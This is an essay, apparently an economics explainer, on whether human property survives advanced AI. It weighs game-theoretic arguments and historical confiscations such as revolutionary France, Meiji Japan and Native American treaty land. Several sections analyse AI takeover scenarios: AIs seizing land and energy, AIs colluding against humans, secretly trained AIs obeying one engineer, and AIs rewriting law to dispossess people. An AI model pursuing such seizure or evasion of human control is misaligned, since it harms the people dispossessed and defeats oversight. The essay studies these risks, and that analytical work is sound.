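| Discount factor d | Value of taxing forever | Value of taking the town, after costs | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | −200 | Tax |
| 0.7 | 133 | 67 | Tax |
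| 0.8 | 200 | 400 | Take |
| 0.9 | 400 | 1,400 | Take |

The AI's patience protected people in Thompson's game, but if the AI has a better use for their resources, patience makes it willing to accept the initial losses from replacing them. Moving to a rival's territory doesn't help much either, because the rival gains from accepting people only if their output is worth more than the land and energy they use. Withholding output is no threat to an AI that can produce more without them. Punishment could still work, because losing a data centre sets the AI back whether or not it needs zinc from humans. So only one of Thompson's three conditions still matters in this case, which is that humans can't punish the AI.

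Thompson acknowledges in his background section that an AI might take resources people are using, but none of his games includes a payoff for using those resources without people. He assumes throughout that the AI gets less after stealing everything than it would from a yearly tax, which is the point in dispute. He suggests in his conclusion that even an indifferent superintelligence may have an incentive to treat people well. But that incentive also has to exceed the value of the resources people use up.

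His argument is more convincing for the early part of a transition, when an AI still depends on human workers, factories and power stations. The history of horses shows that such a period can be long and prosperous. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes how railways replaced horses on long journeys but brought so much extra traffic that demand for horses on short trips rose. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States peaked at over 25 million in 1920. Trucks, tractors and better roads then took over the remaining work, and by 1970 there were about 3 million. People liked horses, but not enough to keep setting aside huge areas of land to feed them. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. That helps only if the AI respects their ownership.

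Sparing humanity might eventually take very little of an AI's energy. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but won't pay for something he doesn't want. All human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people even slightly could keep them alive, but the size of the solar system gives it no reason to care.

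The AI would also give up so little by leaving Earth its sunlight that even a very weak threat could deter it from taking it. If it thought that taking the sunlight carried a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, it would do better to leave Earth alone. But the AI has to start on Earth, where farmland and power stations are a large part of what it can get. It would therefore gain most from taking people's property early on, before it could easily do without that property.

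Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a different reason for restraint. He starts with an economy in which the strong can take from the weak without losing anything. An AI stronger than every human takes everything it has a use for, which leaves people with nothing if it can always use more. Gans then supposes that the AI begins with no power and has to create a second, specialised AI to acquire it. The second AI would want power for its own sake and would keep whatever it seized. The first AI faces the same control problem that humans face, so it never switches the second one on.

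This works only if the first AI can neither seek power itself nor build a specialist that shares its goals. Thompson assumes his AI can control any helpers it creates. An AI much better than people at AI research might well learn to control its helpers. People could also build the power-seeking AI themselves.

### When the AI obeys someone

Owners could still be in danger even if AI is obedient. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that people who worry about controlling AI often forget to ask who will control its controllers. He explores a deliberately extreme scenario in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear falling behind other countries. The companies use their advantage to absorb industries such as energy and logistics, and governments then draw the companies into the security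 state through public-private partnerships. This could give a few people control of much of the economy without anyone breaking the law.

Suppose the winning company is worth $2 trillion today and would be worth $200 trillion if it stayed private. These are the likely results for different owners:

| Who controls the AI | Shareholders of the winner | Other domestic investors | Foreign owners |
|---|---|---|---|
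| The company, under existing law | Become very rich if managers pay them | Gain if the company needs what they own | Same rights on paper, but less power to enforce them |
| A government that nationalises it | Receive whatever price the government sets | Keep their titles and may share in the proceeds | Have no vote on how it shares the proceeds |
| A few people who seize power | Keep what the rulers allow | Safest while the rulers need them | Depend on their own governments |

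Under private control, someone with $10,000 of the company's shares would end up with $1 million if managers passed the profits on to shareholders. But executives who command the AI could issue new shares to themselves or move its most valuable work into another company they own. Courts could stop them as long as the state remained stronger than the company.

Investors in other companies would have less protection. Carvalho points out that an AI company could harm a business it disliked by refusing it access to essential software. The owners might then have to sell on the AI company's terms. The owner of a power station could bargain harder until the AI company could build its own. Carvalho thinks AI companies could also cut off a whole country, which would work like a national strike. Businesses there could then lose most of their value, even though their owners kept every share.

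If the government nationalised the company, what shareholders received would depend mainly on timing. If it paid the market price before investors expected the company to win, the same person would get $10,000 and miss out on the other $990,000. If it waited until the share price reflected the company's full future value, paying fairly would cost $200 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. A government would therefore have a strong reason to act early or pay less than the full price.

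A single dominant power might not need to buy a company. Carvalho notes that governments have nationalised factories or placed them under state control during major wars, and that Henry Ford switched from making cars to bombers in the Second World War. Ford's company stayed in private hands, so a government can direct what a company makes without cancelling its shares.

Other domestic investors might benefit as citizens if the government shared the AI's earnings. In Olson's theory, a democratic majority takes less than a dictator because its members earn money in the market and lose some of it when high taxes reduce output. That restraint would weaken if most voters no longer earned money in the market. Foreign investors would have no vote, and a government that saw the AI as a weapon might refuse to let their companies use it.

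MacAskill and Moorhouse, like GovAI, warn that a small group could also seize the government. A president could order officials to deploy AIs that obey only the president, or an engineer could secretly train an AI to obey the engineer. Either could then rule with very little human help.

Shareholders of the winning company would be especially at risk, because they would have a legal claim to what kept the new rulers in power. The rulers could cancel the shares, or remove only their votes and most of their dividends. Only shareholders who belonged to the ruling group or had its favour could expect to keep their full stake.

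Other investors would be safer while the rulers needed their businesses and workers. Their safety would also depend partly on how long the rulers expected to stay in power. A $1 million asset that brings in $30,000 a year in tax takes more than 33 years to yield its full value. Olson argues that a ruler who expects only ten years in power will take the asset instead. Obedient AI guards could make rulers feel more secure and so more willing to wait for the tax. But by Robinson's reasoning, secure rulers might still want to weaken rich people outside their group, who could pay for an opposition.

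Carvalho thinks this dependence on other people could disappear once AI and robots do the work and the fighting. The rulers would then have no selfish reason to fund schools or give people an income. In his worst case, they make the same calculation as the AI in the mining town and see no reason for most people to exist, because machines can provide the same services with less energy.

But human rulers usually care about somebody, so their relatives, allies and perhaps fellow citizens could keep their property even if they produced nothing. Foreign owners would have fewer such ties. They would be safest if their own governments could still retaliate, for example by threatening the rulers' data centres, as in the first of Thompson's games.

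## Would many AIs keep a law of property that protects humans?

If no single power dominates, AIs will have to deal with one another as well as with people, and they may need laws to do it. In his 2009 blog post "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson argued that those laws could protect people too. When he had asked his students what sort of robots they wanted, most said weak, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop around the same time mostly accepted powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

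Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. He compared people living among far abler machines to retirees choosing a country, who look for friends, low prices and little crime, and hardly care what the locals value. People would have few skills to sell, so they would mainly need neighbours who respected their property. If the machines used the same law among themselves and with humans, he expected people to have a long and comfortable retirement.

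But countries welcome retirees partly because they bring money with them, and retirees who dislike their treatment can leave. Humans would already be living in the machines' country, on land the machines could use, and would bring no savings from abroad.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson proposed strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. He argued that if these became a deep part of legal practice, later generations would hesitate to break them, because doing so might undermine other contracts too. He accepted that this might not work in every scenario. It works only if AIs believe that breaking contracts with humans would threaten the contracts they have with each other.

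### Assadi's argument from the fear of being next

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, uses Alaska to explain why they might. Alaska has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. Seizing the wealth would give every other American about $3,000. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone would then wonder whose property was next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even the winners would find less to buy.

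He therefore wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own property. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest its earnings and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own everything, but it would lose what it had if it revolted and failed.

This would be expensive for some owners from the start. People could still own land, chip makers and other companies, but nobody could own an AI, so an AI company's shareholders would depend on what its AIs agreed to pay. On the podcast AXRP in February 2026, interviewer Daniel Filan asked why anyone would then pay to build an AI. Assadi answered that a company could train its AIs to hand over their wages, or the law could give it a share of their earnings. Filan pointed out that a company that could do that could presumably train AIs to do whatever it wanted, which would make property rights much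 less important. Assadi agreed that property rights would be pointless if such training were sure to work forever, but he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations and wants property law to be in place when they do.

His argument rests on four claims, and any of them could be false:

- AIs will have long-term goals that property can help them achieve.
- Each AI would lose more from insecure property than it would gain from a share of what humans own.
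- AIs would take the robbery of humans as a sign that they could be next.
- No AI, or united group of AIs, will be strong enough to do without everyone else.

Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and would gain 5 if AIs seized and divided up what humans own. If the seizure would raise its own chance of later losing everything by more than about 5 percentage points, the AI is better off without it. If its share would be only 0.1, an extra risk of 0.1 percentage points would be enough to deter it. People might therefore become safer as their share of total wealth shrinks, but only if AIs see some risk to themselves from the seizure.

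### Could AIs agree to rob only humans?

On AXRP, Filan doubted that AIs would keep such a law, and suggested that they could take property from only those who no longer do anything useful. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will also become obsolete and then have only their savings, so they would be foolish to support a rule that takes everything from those who are no longer useful.

This gives AIs one of the reasons young people have for leaving pensioners' savings alone. Young people hope to retire one day, but they also care about their parents and would find a mass seizure hard to organise. AIs may not care about humans in that way, and may be much better at organising.

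AIs have less obvious reason to fear a rule that applied only to humans, because an obsolete AI does not turn into a human. But robbing one group can still hurt others. According to the historian Pieter Emmer, when the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent, lenders could not recover their money from those in prison, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones. Assadi's own example is Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to persecute members of his own congregation. His experience shows that a government can widen its choice of victims, but not that it usually will. People can also profit from a seizure for years before they become targets themselves.

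Assadi also doubts that the world would split into AIs and humans. He expects many alliances to include both, unless people deny rights to all AIs and so give them a common grievance. Shared finances would complicate a split, but AIs could work around them. If an AI had lent $600,000 against a human's $1 million house, AIs that seized the house could repay the lender in full and still have $400,000 to divide. Much therefore depends on whether the weaker AIs conclude that the strong now take whatever they like, in which case they will resist, or that humans are a special case, which would give them little reason to.

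Some AIs might never become obsolete. Filan imagined a workforce with no humans, in which 60% were AIs as clever as any could ever be and 40% were weaker AIs. Assadi said that if the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan answered that the strongest could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs. Humans' safety would partly depend on how hard it was to destroy a computer in such a world, which neither of them knew.

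Filan also asked why, if the strong spare the weak to set an example for anyone stronger still, people kill pigs. Assadi said that pigs don't follow any rule against killing, and that few people have thought about how future AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk have thought about this and still aren't vegetarian, which is slight evidence against Assadi's argument.

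If AIs could act as one, they would have no need to fear each other. Assadi thinks such unity is unlikely, because even perfectly rational parties bargain badly when they hide their strengths or can't commit to future actions. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one could hide a back door in it. Still, AIs may be less varied than his argument requires. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects the AIs that write and interpret law to run on just a few underlying models, so their decisions could be highly correlated. Many AIs might therefore behave more like a few parties.

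Property law could also collapse without any agreement to end it. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that the first seizure would make others more likely. If 200 AIs decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one seizes property. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

His argument is also weaker against partial seizures. He accepts that these can be profitable, and he thinks Thomas Jefferson's plan to press Native Americans into selling most of their land would have been. An owner could lose most of an estate this way even if AIs kept property law.

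### When trade is worth more than war

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, also want AIs to own property, but mainly so that they can trade with people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts from today's law, under which an AI is its owner's property. If a company finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals, it will shut the AI down or retrain it. A capable AI would expect this, and so would have a reason to disable people before they can act. The threat of punishment would not deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

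They describe this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. The numbers are only illustrative.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without AI rights | Payoffs with AI rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 3 each per trade, so over 5,000 each after 1,667 trades |

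Without rights, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful.

A law against deleting AIs might not be enough to prevent conflict. Suppose humans keep AIs working for them but treat them better. The AIs will fight unless their payoff is more than 1,000, and humans would do better to leave the AIs alone unless they keep more than 3,000. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to share. They have enough if the prize for a successful attack is 5,000, but no such arrangement can work if the prize is 3,999.

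A peace treaty doesn't help either, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could go to court if the other didn't deliver. Each trade is small, but an attack would end all future trades.

Even then, a side that expects an attack does best to attack first, so each side has to believe that the other will keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think that passing such a law would help convince AIs that humans intend to keep trading.

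Their total of 5,000 ignores that a trade is worth less the longer it is delayed. They write that including this would generally just mean more trades are needed, but if delay reduces the value enough, no number of trades is sufficient. If delay makes each trade worth a fraction d of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Suppose the two sides trade once a day, and the AIs could double their resources every year by investing them. Endless trade is then worth only about 1,600 to the AIs, so they attack unless the trades become more valuable over time.

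The game also treats humans as a single player. Like Thompson's games, it gives much more protection to workers than to owners.

### When people have little left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans have nothing to offer, both sides are back in the first game. AIs might buy land and minerals from people, but those sales would end once the AIs had what they wanted. In the long run, their argument holds only if human labour stays valuable.

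Whether AIs would keep a law of property that protects humans depends partly on what the AIs are short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers and is better than people at every job. If it is short of chips, it may still hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live, and the chips that would have controlled repair robots can search for primes instead. If it is short of energy, people use energy that it needs, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

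Assadi's argument requires AIs to be wary of one another, but it doesn't require people to work. Trade could protect people even from AIs that act together, as long as those AIs need human labour. People would therefore be in most danger if AIs were both united and self-sufficient. In Thompson's argument, AIs compete for human producers, which would protect people only if the AIs were rivals and needed human labour.

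AIs might still leave people some property to avoid the destruction of a war. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% on average, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. But if AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% and people only 4%. A settlement would then leave people with between 4% and 24%. If people owned half of everything beforehand, they would lose more than half of their property even without a war.

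### Taking property by legal means

AIs could also take human property without breaking any law. Suppose an AI company could earn $100,000 a year from a family's land, and a new law taxes all land at 95% of what the land could earn. The family would owe $95,000 a year. They could sell, but a buyer who keeps only $5,000 a year won't pay much for the land. AIs that own land pay the same tax, so the law singles nobody out and gives other AIs less reason to fear for their own property. AIs might still oppose the tax because it costs them money, but those that own little land could gain from it.

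A reader's comment under *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines a hundred trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. Ten billion humans could not outvote them. The AIs offer to pay for the oxygen of everyone now alive, but anyone born later has to buy it at market prices. The reader also suggests that hyperinflation could wipe out old fortunes.

AIs might not need a vote to shape the law, since they could draft and interpret it themselves. A city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American judges already use AI to help write their opinions. Kolt warns that AIs could loosen the rules that apply to them and write laws that humans can't understand or obey. They might also change the rules faster than people can learn them, so an owner could lose a house by missing a deadline that no human knew about.

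Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse case, in which human governments tax AIs that have no vote. They point out that non-citizens can't vote in many American elections, and that foreign companies operating abroad have no American free-speech rights. Yet few governments tax either group so heavily that its property rights become worthless, because both sides would lose the benefits of trade. The same incentive could protect a human minority among AIs, but only while people still had something to sell.

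### Whether there would be time

All these protections take time to establish. Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually because their abilities are so uneven. When he wrote, around the start of 2026, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. AIs would therefore need people for a good while, and would build up savings under human law. By the time they no longer needed human workers, they would depend on that law to deal with one another. He thinks seizure is most likely if a very powerful society of AIs suddenly appears outside the human legal system.

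He put the chance of an intelligence explosion from software alone at 5–10%. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, which makes such a low figure harder to defend, though it doesn't show that an explosion is coming. On AXRP, he said the worst case was one AI improving very fast, since it wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation. He thought one AI improving slowly, or twenty improving fast, would be less dangerous but still worse than many improving slowly.

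Rapid progress also gives humans a reason to strike first. If they expect AIs to be stronger than them next year, they may want to attack while they can still win. AIs that foresee this won't trust human promises. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. But AI companies already use AIs to build better ones, so limiting AIs' rights would not slow progress much unless governments also restrained the companies.

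Software could complete 1,667 trades in an afternoon, but it would take much longer for legislatures to give AIs property rights and for courts to show that they will enforce those rights against humans. Assadi's argument also depends on AIs having savings worth protecting, and under today's law they can't own anything. If they became strong enough to seize human property before the law changed, they would have no property of their own to put at risk by doing so.

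## What happened to owners in earlier upheavals

What happened to owners in earlier upheavals is more mixed than either side of the AI debate suggests, and some owners who are famous for losing everything kept a good deal. People who expect owners to do well from AI tend to think of the Industrial Revolution, while those who expect them to lose everything think of conquest or revolution.

### British landowners

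Around 1700, Britain's farmland was worth four to five years of national income and made up more than half of the country's wealth. Today it is a negligible share, mainly because other kinds of wealth grew so much. Farmland prices rose through the first three-quarters of the nineteenth century. Then cheap imported food brought on a long farm depression, and by the early 1900s land prices had fallen by almost two-thirds.

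Historians used to date the aristocracy's decline from this depression. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, checked the claim against the probate records of 3,074 hereditary peers, which give the value of what each left at death. The peers' average wealth rose in real terms while land prices collapsed. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had already moved into shares and other assets, but the records give only a total for each estate, so they don't show how many did. Rothery (2007), in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, found that lesser landowners in three counties also kept their wealth by moving it out of land.

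The big losses came later, as taxes rose. The top rate of inheritance tax went from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, then recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. Peers therefore kept roughly three-quarters of their purchasing power over the century. But British incomes per head grew about fivefold in that time, so peers' wealth fell by about 85% relative to those incomes. Cummins (2021), in *Where Is the Middle Class*, found that the share of English wealth held by the richest 1% also fell, from 73% in 1892 to 20% in 1992.

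The averages probably overstate the old families' wealth in one way and understate it in another. An earlier paper, Bond and Morton's *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), found that rich businessmen with new titles had masked a decline between the wars. But the probate figures leave out trusts and the family land that heirs could not freely sell, which included most of the great estates. The paper cites the historian John Beckett's finding that in 1980 half of large landowners still had all or much of the core estate their family had owned a century before.

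### Confiscation in revolutionary France

Nobles in the Eure, a department in Normandy, ended up with only about 6% less land after the French Revolution, according to Bodinier (1991), *La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le departement de l'Eure*. They had owned at least 125,000 hectares, or between a fifth and a quarter of the department's land. People arguing about AI sometimes ask how much of their capital French nobles kept after the Revolution, and expect the answer to be very little.

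The French revolutionary government confiscated about 80,000 hectares in the Eure, almost all from nobles who had fled abroad or whose heirs had fled. It sold only 23,370 hectares. Most of the rest went back to the families after Napoleon's amnesty and the return of the monarchy. Relatives and front men also bought back some of what was sold, which cut the families' loss to just under 16,000 hectares. Meanwhile, other nobles bought about 7,100 hectares of Church and Crown land, and some bought the estates of nobles who had fled.

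Relatives who stayed behind could often buy land back cheaply. The state claimed a fugitive's share of an inheritance while the parents were still alive, but the other heirs kept their shares. One fugitive's sisters bought the family château and 319 hectares for 262,999 livres, of which only 59,364 went to the state.

The 6% is a net figure for nobles as a group, and many individual families were ruined. Most of those who lost everything recovered none of their land. In 1825 the monarchy gave them bonds paying 3% a year, but half of the claimants in the Eure got no more than a few hundred francs a year. The bonds did not compensate for furniture, gold or a decade of lost rent. Nobles had also lost their feudal dues, which do not appear in a count of hectares. These figures come from only one department.

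The Church lost practically everything. According to Deseau's *Land Reform and Productivity* (2025), about 6% of France's land passed from the Church to new owners, mostly rich townspeople and farmers, between 1790 and 1795. The Church had no relatives to bid for the land on its behalf, and the restored monarchy did not return the land sold during the Revolution.

Deseau used monasteries' income to estimate how much of their land came up for sale in different parts of France. Areas where the estimate was twice as high had wheat yields about 8% higher in 1852. Buyers had put together larger farms and bought more machinery, contrary to Guive Assadi's argument that people stop investing once they have seen others lose their property. The buyers had good reason to feel safe, because the constitution of 1814 guaranteed their titles even though the king's supporters wanted the land back.

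### How Japan bought out the samurai

Most samurai owned little or no land. They lived on hereditary stipends, usually in rice, from the shogun or a regional lord. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* puts samurai at 5–6% of a population of about 30 million. A new central government, led mostly by samurai, took power in 1868 and abolished the stipends within eight years.

Japan's Meiji government began by cutting samurai stipends. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, calculates that the defeated shogun's retainers had lost 82% of their stipends by January 1870. The regional lords' retainers had lost 44% by 1871. The lords themselves did far better. Each kept a tenth of his domain's revenue, which was often more than his household had been spending, and many later lived off investments.

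In 1876 the Japanese government made samurai exchange their remaining stipends for bonds. Those with large stipends got bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income, paying 5% interest, while those with small ones got up to 14 years' income at up to 7%. A samurai on 2,000 yen a year could get a 10,000-yen bond that paid 500 yen a year, a quarter of the old income. One on 20 yen could get a 280-yen bond that paid 19.60 yen, nearly the full amount. Samurai Archives, a history wiki, puts the losses at 10% to 75%. Rice prices then roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, so the interest bought about half as much rice.

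Samurai had once been Japan's soldiers, but the government introduced conscription in 1873, three years before it made them exchange their stipends for government bonds. Some samurai rebelled, and the new army defeated them. Others welcomed the change. Abei Iwane, who came from the side that lost the civil war of 1868–69, pressed his local governor for permission to give up his stipend because he thought anyone with an unearned income was taking the fruits of someone else's labour. The same complaint could be made about humans who lived entirely on dividends.

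The domains' creditors are an even clearer comparison, because they all held similar claims but fared differently. By Nakamura's estimate, the new government in effect cancelled about 80% of the domains' debts, and big Osaka moneylenders went bankrupt one after another. Foreign lenders, who had powerful governments behind them, received 3.45 million yen in cash out of the 4 million they were owed. The government also quietly let domains repay the farmers who had lent to them, because it feared an armed revolt.

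### Russia after 1917 and China after 1949

Russia's Bolsheviks abolished the landlords' property rights without compensation the day after they seized power. A few months later they repudiated the tsar's debts. French savers had invested about 12 billion gold francs in Russian securities. In 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the matter, roughly 1% of the original sum measured in gold.

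China's Communists seized the landlords' land in the early 1950s and killed a great many of them. Factory owners kept their factories longer because the new state needed people who could run them. In 1956 the state took over the remaining private firms and promised the owners 5% a year on the assessed value. The payments ended in 1966 with the Cultural Revolution, so owners received about half of that value. American claimants got 41 cents on the dollar in 1979, without interest, after the United States had held frozen Chinese assets for decades as leverage.

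Assadi's warning fits Russia and China much better than it fits France. Peasants who gained land from Russian landlords began losing it to collective farms in 1929. Chinese peasants lost theirs within a few years of getting it.

### Land held under treaty

Native Americans had bargaining power as long as Europeans wanted furs from them and rival empires wanted them as allies. Both advantages had faded by the early nineteenth century, while settlers wanted more and more land.

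Treaties did not always protect owners. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux and agreed that they could not lose any land unless three-quarters of their adult men consented. Prospectors then found gold, and in 1877 Congress took the hills with the signatures of about 10% of the men. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could break such treaties on its own authority. In 1980 it upheld an award of more than $100 million for the Black Hills, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

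Much of the later loss was legal. An 1887 law split reservations into family plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers, and many families then lost their plots through debt, fraud or unpaid taxes. Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

In 1840, Britain promised the Māori of New Zealand undisturbed possession of their lands. The colonial government confiscated over a million hectares after a series of wars. It also set up a court that replaced communal ownership with individual titles, which were much easier to buy. Māori held about 80% of the North Island in 1860 and about 40% by 1890.

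Settlers' own property remained secure in both countries. This is strong evidence that AIs could single out humans, because settlers did not treat the seizure of indigenous land as a threat to their own farms.

### What the owners who kept property had in common

| Owners | Useful to the new power? | Could they resist or leave? | Who controlled the law? | Time taken | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
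| British peers | Yes, as investors and politicians | Yes, through Parliament | Largely the peers, until 1911 | Over a century | About 75% of purchasing power |
| Nobles in the Eure | Some, as officials and officers | Many fled while relatives stayed | The new state, later their allies | About 20 years | About 94% of their land, as a group |
| French Church | Much less than before | Hardly | The new state | About 5 years | Almost nothing |
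| Samurai | Less after conscription | Their revolts failed | Other former samurai | 8 years | Much of the small stipends, little of the large |
| French holders of Russian securities | No | No | The new state | Months | About 1% |
| Chinese factory owners | Yes, for a while | Some left early | The new state | 17 years | About half the assessed value |
| Native Americans, from 1887 | Very little | No longer | Congress and its courts | 47 years | About 35% of their remaining land |

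The speed of an upheaval only partly explains how much owners lost. The fastest seizure, in Russia, was among the most complete, but Native Americans also lost most of their land, over generations. British peers used the time in a slow transition to buy shares, whereas the slow pace in North America allowed more settlers to arrive.

Being useful helped owners only while others needed them. Chinese factory owners and Native American allies were treated reasonably for years, until the other side could do without them. The ability to cause trouble seems to have protected people more reliably, as it did for Japan's farmers and foreign lenders.

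A shared legal system protected owners only if they had influence over the people who ran it. Sioux land rights were clear on paper, but the only court that could enforce them belonged to the government that had taken the land. The nobles of the Eure had relatives who could bid at the auctions and a king who later returned their forests. Many owners might have such connections if people remain in charge of AI, but they would have far fewer among AIs that had taken over.

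### Why the record may mislead

In all seven cases, both the winners and the losers were human. The winners still needed farmers, clerks and soldiers, and the losers could work for a living, as former samurai did when they became teachers and policemen. An owner whose labour was worth nothing would not have that option. Human conquerors also sometimes had consciences, and their descendants have paid some compensation. AIs might be worse in this respect, or better if their makers succeed in building them to respect property. Seven cases are too few to show which is more likely, especially since they aren't a random sample.

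A different problem with figures on long-run investment returns is that they come mostly from countries where markets survived. In 1999 the economists Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann compared 39 stock markets from 1921 onwards. American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, the American rate multiplies an investment about 24 times and the median rate less than twice, before dividends. Someone who plans for an AI transition using American returns is assuming that their own country will be as lucky as America was.

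Spreading money across countries used to be a good way to limit losses from an upheaval. By one estimate, Russia made up about 6% of the world's stock market value in 1900, so an investor who held every market in proportion to its size would have lost about 6% to the revolution and kept the shares in London and New York. This works only if the upheaval leaves some markets alone, and a single AI that took over the world would have no reason to spare any country's market.

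## What owners could lose through dilution, taxation and new forms of capital

Owners could lose much of their economic position even if every market survived the arrival of advanced AI and nobody stole anything. How much that would matter depends on what they can do with their wealth once machines work as well as people.

Today it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. The best engineers are rare, hard for an outsider to recognise and often committed to a particular mission. If the best engineer were an AI, a company could run as many copies as it could afford chips for. Companies could then turn money into results much more directly, and people with talent but no money would lose their usual way to get ahead.

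In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel make a related argument about wages. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as rich people accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. Trammell and Patel think this has long limited inequality, contrary to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality keeps growing until wars or spendthrift heirs break up large fortunes. Robots that can do the work and build more robots would remove that limit. Almost all income would then go to owners, and nearly everything would eventually belong to people who were rich at the time of the transition and saved the most, or to their heirs.

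Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that the owners' share of income could rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. Investors add machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value, plus perhaps 3–5% a year to compensate them for waiting. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year, so a chip has to earn about a third of its price each year. Investors would stop adding machines if returns fell below that level, perhaps when owners were receiving 70% of all income and workers the rest. Faster AI progress makes machines better at replacing people but also makes existing machines obsolete sooner.

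People might also keep paying for human company and attention. In Patel's conversation with Imas and Trammell, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human print fell sharply, while bids for the AI print did not change. Trammell's best guess is that such spending will stay a small part of the economy. He said a Mongolian of the distant past might have expected people to tire of horses and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers, but people invented new things to buy. Imas admitted that nobody has the data to settle this.

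### A growing fortune and a shrinking share

Suppose that wealth earns 30% a year after inflation. One owner spends 3% of their wealth at the end of each year, while everyone else reinvests everything. After 50 years the owner has about 109,000 times as much as at the start, so $100,000 has become nearly $11 billion. But everyone else's wealth has grown about 498,000-fold, so the owner's share of the total has fallen to 22% of what it was.

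| What the owner does | Growth in wealth over 50 years | Share compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 30% and spends nothing | 498,000 times | 100% |
| Earns 30% and spends 3% of wealth a year | 109,000 times | 22% |
| Earns 25% and spends nothing | 70,000 times | 14% |
| Earns 25% and spends 3% of wealth a year | 15,000 times | 3% |
| Earns 30%, pays half the return in tax and spends nothing | 1,100 times | 0.2% |

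Large investors can afford better advice and buy into companies before they list on a stock market, so a small investor might earn 25% when others earn 30%. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, according to Trammell and Patel. They think AI could also narrow the gap in returns, for instance by making it easier to pool small savings or to value a company's technology from outside.

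People's wealth also depends on how much risk they take. Imagine a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. Someone who stakes 20% of their wealth each time will typically have about 7.5 times as much after 100 rounds. Someone who stakes half will typically have lost 97%, even though the odds favoured them in every round. The 20% comes from the Kelly rule, which gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Trammell and Patel show that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who invest roughly this way end up with almost all the wealth.

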